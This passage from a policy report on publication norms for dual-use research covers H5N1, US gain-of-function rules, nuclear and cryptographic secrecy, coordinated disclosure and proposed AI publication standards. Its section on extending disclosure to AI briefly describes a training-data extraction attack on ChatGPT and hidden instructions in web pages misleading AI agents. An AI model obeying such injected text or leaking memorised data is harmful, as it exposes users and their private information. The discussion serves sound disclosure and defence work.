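The reversal can be defended as a response to new evidence, since the board had seen clearer papers and heard confidential briefings. It may equally have happened because the option the board recommended in December did not exist in practice, which by March in effect left only full publication or suppression. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the split vote on Fouchier's paper suggests that the evidence alone did not settle the matter.

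The journals' part of the process delayed the papers by some months and made them clearer, but removed nothing essential from them. The dispute began only after the experiments were complete, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts.

The research pause did better. Its organisers planned it for 60 days but extended it until January 2013, although no law required it. When they ended it, they told researchers with US funding to wait until the government had decided its own conditions, which it began to apply the following month.

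### How often journals use their policies

The 2003 statement did not lead most journals to adopt a written policy on dual-use papers. Of the 155 biomedical journals that replied to a survey David Resnik and colleagues published in 2011, only 7.7% had one. Another survey, published in 2012, covered 127 chief editors of life-science journals in 27 countries. About three quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider dual-use risks, but only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and none had ever refused a paper on those grounds.

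Policies have since become more common, at least among prominent journals. In a recent count of leading journals, roughly half of those in the life sciences had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of those in AI. The rise from 7.7% is partly due to sampling, because the earlier survey covered a much wider range of journals and famous journals are more likely to have formal policies. The AI figure is weak evidence about policies at conferences such as NeurIPS.

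The norm may have had an effect even without refusals. Seriously dangerous papers are rare, so most editors may never have received one. Some authors may have removed details before submission or dropped a project, and a survey of editors would miss both. But the surveys do contradict the idea that journals were a working barrier. An editor who had never handled a dual-use paper would have had to improvise when one arrived, probably under pressure from authors who wanted a quick decision.

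Editors also had nobody obvious to consult. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) reported that there was no established process for journal editors or privately funded researchers, and that most scientists had little awareness of biosecurity issues. In 2025 WHO was still bringing publishers together to compare methods, including declarations by authors.

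In a survey that the National Academies ran with the American Association for the Advancement of Science, most respondents preferred self-governance to further mandatory regulation, and only 26% supported greater federal oversight. They thought that individual researchers, institutions, professional societies and journals should judge the dual-use potential of research or encourage a sense of responsibility. Journals had hardly begun to take on that role. The National Academies acknowledge that only 1,570 of the 10,000 scientists invited (15.7%) completed the survey, so its results may not represent the profession.

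Preprints weaken the journals' position further because they bypass journal review. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimated how much sensitive material is openly available. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 for terms from government control lists, and found 2,361 matching papers. They then gave the 1,000 most recent matches to a language model, GPT-4.1, which scored each for signs of dual-use content and flagged 232.

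That is 23% of a sample already selected for worrying words. If the rest of the 2,361 were similar, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged. Even that figure is uncertain, because no panel of experts checked the scores on a large scale, and the model's repeated scores for the same paper did not reach the usual standard of reliability on any of the 17 criteria. A second model gave the same papers an average score of 0.19 out of 5, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. Sharma and colleagues also stress that a flag does not mean anyone could do harm with the paper. Their results are better evidence that a server could cheaply screen papers for human attention than that bioRxiv has many dangerous ones.

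### US policy from 2012 to late 2026

While journals relied on their own judgement, the US government built a separate system around grants. On 29 March 2012, as NSABB was meeting to reconsider the H5N1 papers, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review their own funding for dual-use research of concern. The policy covered seven types of experiment on 15 named agents and toxins. A 2014 policy required universities to help identify such projects, and a 2017 policy set out a higher level of review for research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

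From October 2014 to December 2017, the government also paused new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Such research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or easier to spread.

Funding conditions have their own weaknesses. The 2017 report by the National Academies found that the fixed list missed security concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology, while sometimes restricting work that needed no oversight. Officials can also review only the projects referred to them, so much depends on the person who first classifies a project. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine strongly critical of federal research policy, reports that the panel created for the most dangerous projects saw only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It adds that the panel never examined work on SARS-like coronaviruses in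 Wuhan that NIH had helped to fund. NIH officials have maintained that this work did not meet the definition for review.

In May 2024 the government combined the earlier rules into a single policy that covered a wider range of agents, to take effect a year later. Biosafety practitioners, who would have had to apply it, found it long and unclear, with too little guidance (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The order also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

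The replacement policy arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The US government now refuses to fund research that is intended to produce any of seven dangerous outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. Other projects that might lead to such an outcome can still receive funding after review.

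A scientist who applies for a grant must state in writing whether the project falls into either class. For a doubtful project, a committee of at least five experts at the university helps write a full assessment of risks and benefits. A single national body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. This body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. If a funded project unexpectedly falls into either class, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. The policy makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay, so an institution that falsely certifies compliance can be sued under the False Claims Act.

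Its provisions on publication are much weaker. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" scrutinizing a manuscript more closely than in ordinary peer review. Scientists must describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks. The government is still only asking journals to consider what the editors' statement proposed more than two decades earlier. However, it can require a grant holder to notify a publisher before submission as part of a plan to reduce risk.

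The policy would probably have prevented the H5N1 dispute by denying the experiments funding. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has argued against such experiments for years, welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He thinks it prohibits work like both projects, and notes that most of its seven categories already appeared in a 2004 National Academies report. ASM, the US microbiologists' society, objects that the categories are so broad that they will hinder preparation for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. ASM may be right to resist a restriction on its members' field, but its resistance shows why the government might not leave the decision to the profession.

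Nobody can yet judge how the policy works in practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told institutions in July that projects already flagged would stay paused until NIH had its own rules. The government gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November, still advised institutions to watch for that guidance.

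Two gaps in the policy are directly relevant to AI. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, although refusing could count against them if they later apply for federal funding. The policy also prohibits purely computational research, such as building a model that designs biological agents, only when it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. A group of agencies will monitor work that combines biology with AI.

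### A third party to hold sensitive data

The journals that handled the H5N1 papers had no organisation that could keep the details and decide who should see them. Some editors instead withheld information for a limited time. In 2013 *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. No existing antitoxin was thought to work against it, so the journal let the authors leave out its genetic sequence until an effective one was available. US government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public. But other laboratories could not readily check the claim while the authors controlled the evidence, so secrecy may have prolonged a mistake.

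A team led by Microsoft researchers used a more formal arrangement for a paper published in *Science* in October 2025. The team had studied AI-designed proteins and the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders, partly under a voluntary industry code. The paper is public, but the team placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, and *Science* accepted this in place of full disclosure.

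A researcher who wants the restricted material applies to IBBIS with proof of identity, an affiliation and an intended use. Experts review the application. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, so approval for one part does not give access to the rest. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement allows IBBIS to lift restrictions when the danger has passed, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave money to fund the service long term.

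These provisions specify who holds the details, who approves a request, what a recipient must promise and who pays. Nobody could settle those questions in time in 2012. It also helped that the authors wanted the restriction and planned it before publication, whereas NSABB tried to impose one on two finished papers during an international argument.

The arrangement is only a year old and has not faced a comparable dispute. Applicants from little-known institutions may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate, and data cannot be recovered once a recipient leaks it. There may also be a conflict of interest, because the company whose researchers wrote the paper pays the organisation that decides who may check it. Even so, the arrangement is the most complete answer so far to the practical problem that made redacting the H5N1 papers unworkable. Sharma and colleagues propose something similar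 for journals in general, in which anyone could read the abstract but only researchers who had proved their identity could read the detailed methods. Some genetic databases already require such proof.

### Norms and funding conditions

Professional norms were most effective in the two voluntary pauses of 1974 and 2012. In each case, leading researchers asked for a temporary pause on a short list of experiments, in a field with few capable laboratories, where a scientist who ignored the request would have been easy to identify. However, dependence on public funding may also have contributed to the 2012 pause. Many of the laboratories relied on NIH or a few other public funders, and their leaders had good reason to avoid provoking those funders while governments were considering new rules.

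Funding conditions turned temporary restraint into routine practice. A researcher at a US university does not need to remember Asilomar or agree with it, because a biosafety committee will ask about the experiment, and the university could lose funding if it had no such committee. Norms still mattered, because scientists at Asilomar had worked out most of the rules that NIH then enforced. Without their agreement, NIH would have had to write technical rules for a hostile profession, or Congress might have written them instead.

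The funders arguably deserve less credit. The disaster that people feared in 1975 did not happen, and NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years, so compliance soon became easy. Many companies followed the guidelines without being bound by them, although some local governments, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory. Gain-of-function review, where a strict decision could end a valuable project, has a less impressive record. Funding conditions seem to reliably produce committees, training and reports. They lead to difficult refusals only when someone other than the applicant and the sponsoring agency checks how a project has been classified. The audits in the 2026 policy are a first attempt at such checks.

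Neither approach has achieved much at the point of publication. Journals had a norm but few procedures and no experience, and funders mostly left the subject to journals. NSABB had expertise but no authority. A funder could change this by paying only for projects whose researchers agree in advance to share dangerous details only through controlled access. The new US policy permits funders to set this condition but does not require it. In AI, the same condition would reach university researchers with public grants, but not companies that build models with their own money.

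## What do physics, cryptography and computer security show about agreed restraint?

Funders of biology research could impose restraint because they paid for the work. In nuclear physics, cryptography and computer security, researchers tried to agree on restraint with much less compulsion. The physicists succeeded only after a war began. The cryptographers accepted a review scheme that gradually lost importance, while security researchers developed a routine they still follow.

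### Nuclear physics, 1939–40

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom and releases more neutrons that strike other atoms. Two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the proposal and thought the chain reaction would not work. The historian Spencer Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that they were right about the versions Szilard was then considering.

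In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. Fission could sustain a chain reaction if each split released enough new neutrons, but nobody had yet measured how many it released. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep the work secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely.

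On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying the same question. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard raised the possibility of secrecy and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the Paris team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

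The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. He disliked the idea but agreed to accept a majority decision, and asked the journal to delay printing.

Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme that addressed scientists' main worry about staying silent, which is that a rival will get the credit. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish the date of each discovery, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately, the kind of arrangement that nobody could set up in time for the H5N1 papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a laboratory in Washington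 agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results secret. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined.

Joliot's team refused in early April, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had reported neutrons from uranium in February. Those neutrons were a side effect of fission and could not sustain a chain reaction, so the report revealed less than the team thought. Weart finds several other motives. Joliot believed in open international science. His team expected industrial reactors long before bombs, and feared it would struggle to raise money for them if others published first. It also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as it knew, only two refugees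 were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

On 22 April the Paris team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most American scientists kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper arguing that a reactor would probably work, but he asked the editor of the *Physical Review* not to print it yet, saying it would be courteous to inquire in Washington first (Szilard 1940). The government did not want to intervene. At a meeting of its uranium committee that April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

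Withholding one result that spring may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia, George Pegram, asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later reached the wrong value, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

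Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these individual decisions into a system. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, posted copies to a small subcommittee, and then told the editors which papers to hold back. A limited circle of physicists could still read a sensitive paper, and Breit promised that its author would eventually get public credit, with the original date. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, places his proposal at an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, whereas Weart puts it around the beginning of June.

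In mid-June two Berkeley physicists published a paper on a new element, neptunium, without noticing that it described the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Protests from as far away as Britain helped Breit's case. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, although no law required anyone to cooperate.

The war did most to change minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The field was also small enough to make the plan practicable, since few laboratories could do the experiments and one man could reach the relevant editors by post. But a voluntary code can fail even in wartime. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, points out that the American press code of the First World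 War largely failed because publications outside it printed what its members withheld. In the Second World War, a narrower code that covered only particular types of military information was generally followed.

The physicists also had to rely on self-restraint only briefly. According to the Smyth Report, war work soon absorbed most American physicists, and the flow of papers to the committee almost stopped. From then on, the government employed many who might otherwise have published.

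### Cryptography, 1977–81

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had little competition from universities. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA feared that published research would prompt foreign governments to improve their codes or expose weaknesses in American ones.

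In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to IEEE from his home address, warning that a planned symposium might break arms-export law. IEEE held the symposium, but professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure that the universities would provide legal backing. NSA disowned the letter. The next year it openly asked for a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests. By then the Justice Department had advised, in an internal memorandum that Pierce quotes, that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing was unconstitutional.

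NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said in 1979 that he would seek a law to limit publication unless someone found another solution. The American Council on Education responded in 1980 with a nine-member study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and NSA's own general counsel. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that the group rejected compulsory review because its members had no security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

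Under the scheme they recommended, NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, cut or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could also ignore the advice or decline to take part.

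Davida was the study group's only dissenting member. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that government controls were needed.

By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It raised concerns about two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein puts the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so participation was respectable. NSA still worried that a single paper with a major breakthrough could do serious damage if its author chose not to submit it.

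Accounts of what happened next conflict. Pierce reported in 1984 that researchers had almost entirely ignored the scheme and that NSA was threatening to enforce stricter laws. But a decade later, in a report on cryptography policy, ACM (1994) described the review as still running, although the study group had meant it as a two-year trial. ACM said that some authors had withheld papers at NSA's request and others had made minor changes, but that such requests were rare and researchers no longer felt threatened. By that account, Davida's fear of compulsion had not come true. The scheme probably faded in importance without formally ending.

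It had little power to do more. Authors faced no penalty for not taking part, and a paper might already be circulating by the time NSA read it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, sent its cryptography results to NSA and to other experts at the same time.

Demand for encryption was also growing outside government. American banks moved about $400 billion a day by computer in the early 1980s and needed to protect those transfers. By 1991 Apple, IBM and Microsoft had bought digital-signature technology from RSA Data Security, which sold one of the public-key methods NSA had worried about. The main disputes had shifted to which encryption standards the government would adopt and whether the police could still listen to encrypted telephone calls, questions that reviewing academic papers could not settle.

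### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious web page can take control of a browser. Under coordinated disclosure, she reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the browser, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. She sets a date for publication or agrees on one with the company. The engineers confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch to fix it. The company releases the patch with a notice that usually credits the researcher, and she publishes the details. If the company misses the deadline, she can publish anyway.

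Deadlines vary. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45. The center acts as a go-between when a flaw affects many companies or a company does not answer. Two international standards describe the company's side of the work, but neither sets a universal deadline. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how to receive reports and inform users, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how to investigate and repair flaws internally.

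Large companies usually fix reported flaws in time. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported between 2019 and 2021 and that companies had since fixed. About 85% were fixed within 90 days and about another 10% within a 14-day grace period. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the few flaws that remained unfixed and come from a famous team that deals mostly with wealthy companies, including its own employer. A small manufacturer that receives a report from an unknown student may well respond more slowly.

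The threat of publication matters because a company may otherwise prefer to spend its engineers' time on new products. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosure raised the probability of a company releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Most companies would rather repair a flaw quietly than have customers learn about it from an attacker, so they have good reason to answer researchers politely.

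The researcher gives up very little by waiting. She can still publish, usually within a few months, and she can show that her discovery was important enough for the company to act on it. Many companies also pay rewards and promise not to sue people who follow their reporting rules. If she publishes early, she could lose the reward, the legal protection and some of her colleagues' respect.

### Ethics committees at security conferences

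Coordinated disclosure governs what happens after someone finds a flaw. It does not address harm that researchers may cause while looking for one, which is partly why security conferences set up ethics committees. Hantke, Mrowczynski, Dralle and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, traced this history at the four leading conferences. They read 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms, searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for words related to ethics, and interviewed 20 researchers, half senior and half junior.

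Informal arguments began in the 2000s over research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and the use of leaked personal data. Program committees could then still meet in one room and discuss every paper. The Menlo Report followed in 2012, but none of the four conferences mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota caused the best-known scandal by submitting deliberately flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without its maintainers' consent. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper in 2021, and a public row followed. In 2022 that conference and USENIX Security, another of the four, set up ethics committees. Nine interviewees mentioned the Linux case, though one senior researcher thought it had only accelerated a change already under way. Interviewees also pointed to the growth of the conferences,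 where submissions have more than doubled since 2020, and to the many countries whose universities have no ethics boards.

Like the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, these committees only advise the program chairs. One or two members read each flagged paper and question the authors. The chairs sometimes publish a paper with a statement on its ethics. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) now has a committee too, while ACM's security conference leaves ethics review to the chairs of its subject tracks.

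USENIX Security went further in 2025 and required every paper to include an ethics section. The rule surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of more than 20% in the first submission cycle, mostly because papers lacked the section. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees wanted ethics rules to prevent harm and to make researchers more aware of it. They complained that the four conferences had different rules, which changed from year to year, and that few researchers had any training in ethics. Several warned that stricter rules would encourage authors to have a language model write the section for them.

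Hantke and colleagues recommend a single steering body for all the conferences and have started a public wiki as a first step. They did not measure whether the committees have reduced harm, and researchers who agree to be interviewed about ethics probably care more about it than most. The share of accepted papers with ethics-related terms rose from almost none in the late 2000s to 22.3% in 2024, but this may partly reflect the growth of research on human subjects. There is stronger evidence that security conferences pay attention to ethical conduct during research than that this attention reduces harm.

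### Extending disclosure to AI

AI developers have borrowed parts of coordinated disclosure, and ACL's 30-day rule applies it to papers on new adversarial techniques. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes the remaining parts. Researchers would follow rules of conduct and report flaws in general-purpose AI models on a standard form, so that developers could reproduce a problem and judge its urgency. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of problems, not only conventional security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules.

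Longpre and colleagues also want a better system for passing a report to everyone it affects. This matters more for AI than for most software, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats its competitors' too. A researcher who told only one developer would leave users of other models exposed when she published. But telling every developer would give more people a chance to leak the method, so someone would have to decide who needs to know.

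The procedure can work for AI. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, sometimes began to print passages from its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI in August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later. OpenAI could block that request, but the researchers pointed out that the underlying flaw would remain because the model would still have memorised the text.

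Many AI flaws are of this kind. A developer can train a model to refuse a harmful request or block wording that got past its refusals, but a user may find another wording that works. Instructions hidden in a web page or an email can mislead an AI agent that reads it, because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside text in the same form. Developers can make such attacks harder and limit what the agent can do, but neither measure fully fixes the flaw or reaches open-weight copies already in use.

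Some dangerous abilities are not flaws in the ordinary sense, because a developer that removed them would lose a useful product. A model that finds software weaknesses for defenders, for example, can also find them for attackers. A researcher who discovers a cheap way to strengthen that ability has no vendor to notify and no patch to wait for. Delaying publication can still help if developers add monitoring or defenders repair the most exposed systems in the meantime, but a fixed 90-day deadline forces publication whether or not anyone is safer.

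### Why disclosure lasted

The size of the community alone cannot explain the difference. The physicists and cryptographers worked in small fields, while coordinated disclosure works among thousands of people who may never have met. Small numbers matter most when an agreement depends on everyone's silence. In 1939 one team in Paris was enough to end the physicists' plan. A security researcher who publishes too early can harm the users of one product, but that gives other researchers and companies no reason to abandon coordinated disclosure.

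Whether a fix is possible matters more, because a fix gives the silence a purpose and an end. Szilard could only tell Joliot to wait until publication was no longer dangerous, which might have taken decades. The NSA could not give cryptographers an end date either, because it expected some of its new codes to remain in use until 2030. A browser company needs a few weeks to fix a flaw, after which nearly everyone gains from publication.

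Governments helped less than one might expect. The American government left physicists to organise their own censorship, though the war gave them a reason to do it. The NSA's threats led cryptographers to negotiate but also made them suspicious, especially as the agency wanted secrecy and would be judging their papers. In computer security, coordinated disclosure grew mainly out of dealings between researchers and companies, and the law may help most by leaving researchers alone when they act in good faith.

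Commercial interest worked against restraint in physics and cryptography. Joliot's team hoped to raise money for nuclear power, and banks and software companies wanted strong encryption that anyone could buy. In computer security, by contrast, the company that receives a report of a flaw benefits commercially from a short delay before publication and a good patch.

AI developers have a similar interest when a researcher finds a flaw they can repair, so coordinated disclosure should work fairly well in those cases. They have much less reason to hold back a training method or an open-weight model that makes AI more capable in general, because releasing it can bring them customers and prestige. An agreement to withhold such work would resemble Szilard's 1939 plan, but in a far larger field where authors can post papers without an editor.

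## What would a workable publication standard for dual-use AI contain?

Coordinated disclosure works in computer security because publishing a flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers once a patch exists. AI researchers cannot assume the same about their results. A publication standard for AI therefore needs a way to judge whether a release would mostly help attackers, and rules for releases that would.

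### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication adds harm only through people who can use the knowledge but could not have obtained it otherwise. A would-be poisoner with no scientific training gains little from a paper on protein design, and a well-funded state laboratory may already know what is in it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between these extremes the "Goldilocks zone". Publication reduces harm when defenders learn something new from it, an effective defence is possible and people can adopt that defence cheaply.

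Software flaws meet these conditions well. Attackers often find a flaw without help, engineers can usually remove it within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the patch. AI misuse often exploits social habits instead of code. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Detection software would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people. The defenders may also be large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves and would learn little from publication.

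Invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a software flaw would cause 100 units of harm if nobody published it. Publication doubles the potential harm to 200 but also leads to a patch that blocks 90% of attacks, so actual harm falls to 20. Now suppose a voice-cloning model also starts at 100 units and its release doubles the potential harm, but the resulting defences block only 20% of attacks. Actual harm then rises to 160.

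If publication raises potential harm by a fraction *a*, and the defences it prompts block a fraction *d* of the new total, harm falls only when *d* is greater than *a*/(1 + *a*). Defences must block more than half of the potential harm if publication doubles it, and more than two thirds if publication triples it.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, but a publication standard has to count them. If the voice model were worth 80 units to people who have lost their speech, releasing it would still produce a net gain of 20 units. Publishing the method without the trained model might do better. That might raise potential harm by only 20%, to 120, and with the same defences, actual harm would be 96, slightly below the original 100. If this version kept half the benefit, the net gain would be 44 units.

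Nobody can estimate these quantities accurately for a real paper, but the sum still helps reviewers identify which quantity they disagree about and compare several forms of release. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a scientific insight mostly helps skilled attackers, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. Reviewers should therefore decide separately whether to release each component.

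Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask which publication decision they would want the whole field to make. They would exclude the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because somebody else will soon publish it. Their approach is a good answer to the problem of marginal risk, although a researcher who follows it can lose credit for a discovery. They tentatively conclude that publication worsens security in a significant fraction of AI cases, but they reason from examples and do not measure how often this happens.

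### Six recommendations and six risks

In its 2021 paper, Partnership on AI made two recommendations to each of three groups, including researchers and research leaders. Researchers should report more about their work, including its purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power it used. The last of these helps others judge who could reproduce a model. Researchers should also discuss consequences routinely with colleagues. Research leaders should review possible harms from the start of a project and commend staff who identify them.

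Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers to assess how well a paper discusses the consequences of its research. A separate process, with experts from several fields, should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full. Partnership on AI separates these tasks because they call for different expertise. It also warns against judging a paper only by the dangers its authors list, since authors may hide serious risks if they fear rejection.

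It also saw six risks in its own advice:

- The extra work could cost authors and overstretched reviewers more time than it is worth.
- Slow or arbitrary decisions could make researchers resent the whole effort.
- A completed review could create a false sense of security.
- Authors could conceal serious risks or understate their contribution, and a published list of misuses could give attackers ideas.
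- Researchers could avoid valuable basic work, and science could become less open.
- Reviewers from different cultures, or with different values, could reach different decisions about the same paper.

Reviewers at NeurIPS often disagreed in 2021, which supports the last concern. A standard can reduce such disagreement by naming the kinds of paper that need a risk review, but Partnership on AI offered only an incomplete list of factors. It also left each venue to work out who would decide.

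### Three tiers of disclosure

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about who decides. Its proposal covers papers that claim a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, has adequate safeguards or falls below a danger threshold. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold in EU law for models with systemic risk. The proposal also covers papers that report any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking autonomously. Authors would list each safety claim, identify the exact system they tested and request one of three tiers.

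**Public disclosure** is the default. Authors release the test questions, code, scoring rules and model version, so that anyone can repeat the test.

**Controlled disclosure** applies when public release would create a material risk. A confidential panel examines the evidence, and the public gets a summary with reasons for any omissions.

**Claim-restricted disclosure** applies when authors cannot share the evidence for a result, even in confidence. They may mention the result as context, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

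The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They would be academics with no recent funding from a leading AI company, or staff of government AI safety institutes. Under an appendix, researchers from outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could also serve, provided no single developer supplies most of the evaluator's funding. Members would withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years.

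The evidence would stay on the secure systems of a host, such as a government institute, an evaluator or an academic laboratory, and panel members could not keep copies. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with each paper. In an invented example, the panel accepts a claim based on 2,400 test questions but notes that the scoring model's results differed from those of human judges on about 8% of a sample.

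Vishwarupe and colleagues propose penalties that increase with the severity of the breach. Authors who justify their tier badly would have to revise the paper. If they refused to accept a different tier, the conference would treat the claim as weaker and label it "Restricted Claim". The conference would reject a paper if its authors had asked for confidentiality in bad faith, and in the most serious instances it could open a conduct case. NeurIPS would start with a checklist, try the panel on at most five papers in the second year, and add labels and penalties in the third.

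The proposal has a gap for dual-use research. It tests the evidence behind reassuring claims, so authors who make no such claim and report no dangerous test could release hazardous weights without review. To close the gap, a conference would have to assign tiers to code, data and weights as well as to evidence.

### Disclosure forms and use conditions

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from how research is used, particularly by armed forces. When submitting a paper, authors would complete a form listing foreseeable military uses and the circumstances in which they would object to deployment. They could attach use conditions, such as a ban on using the work in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Repositories that host code and models would display these conditions in machine-readable form. Repositories could also limit access, remove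 material after a breach and require users to report deployments.

These measures are based on a proposal to give institutions such as universities a formal veto over the transfer and deployment of research. Sahoo and colleagues say that the veto should not cover publication. This protects free inquiry, but a university cannot veto the use of weights that anyone can download. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that people can copy material, lie about their purpose or work in a country where the repository has no legal power.

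One argument for the veto is a mathematical model in which responsibility weakens as more organisations become involved. With the model's default settings, about 13% of responsibility remains enforceable in a chain of six organisations, compared with 100% under a veto. However, the 100% is an assumption built into the model, so the model provides no evidence that a veto would work. Use conditions are most likely to influence companies and universities that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They will be easier to enforce where access is controlled, because each recipient is known and has signed an agreement.

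### An invented paper, from submission to decision

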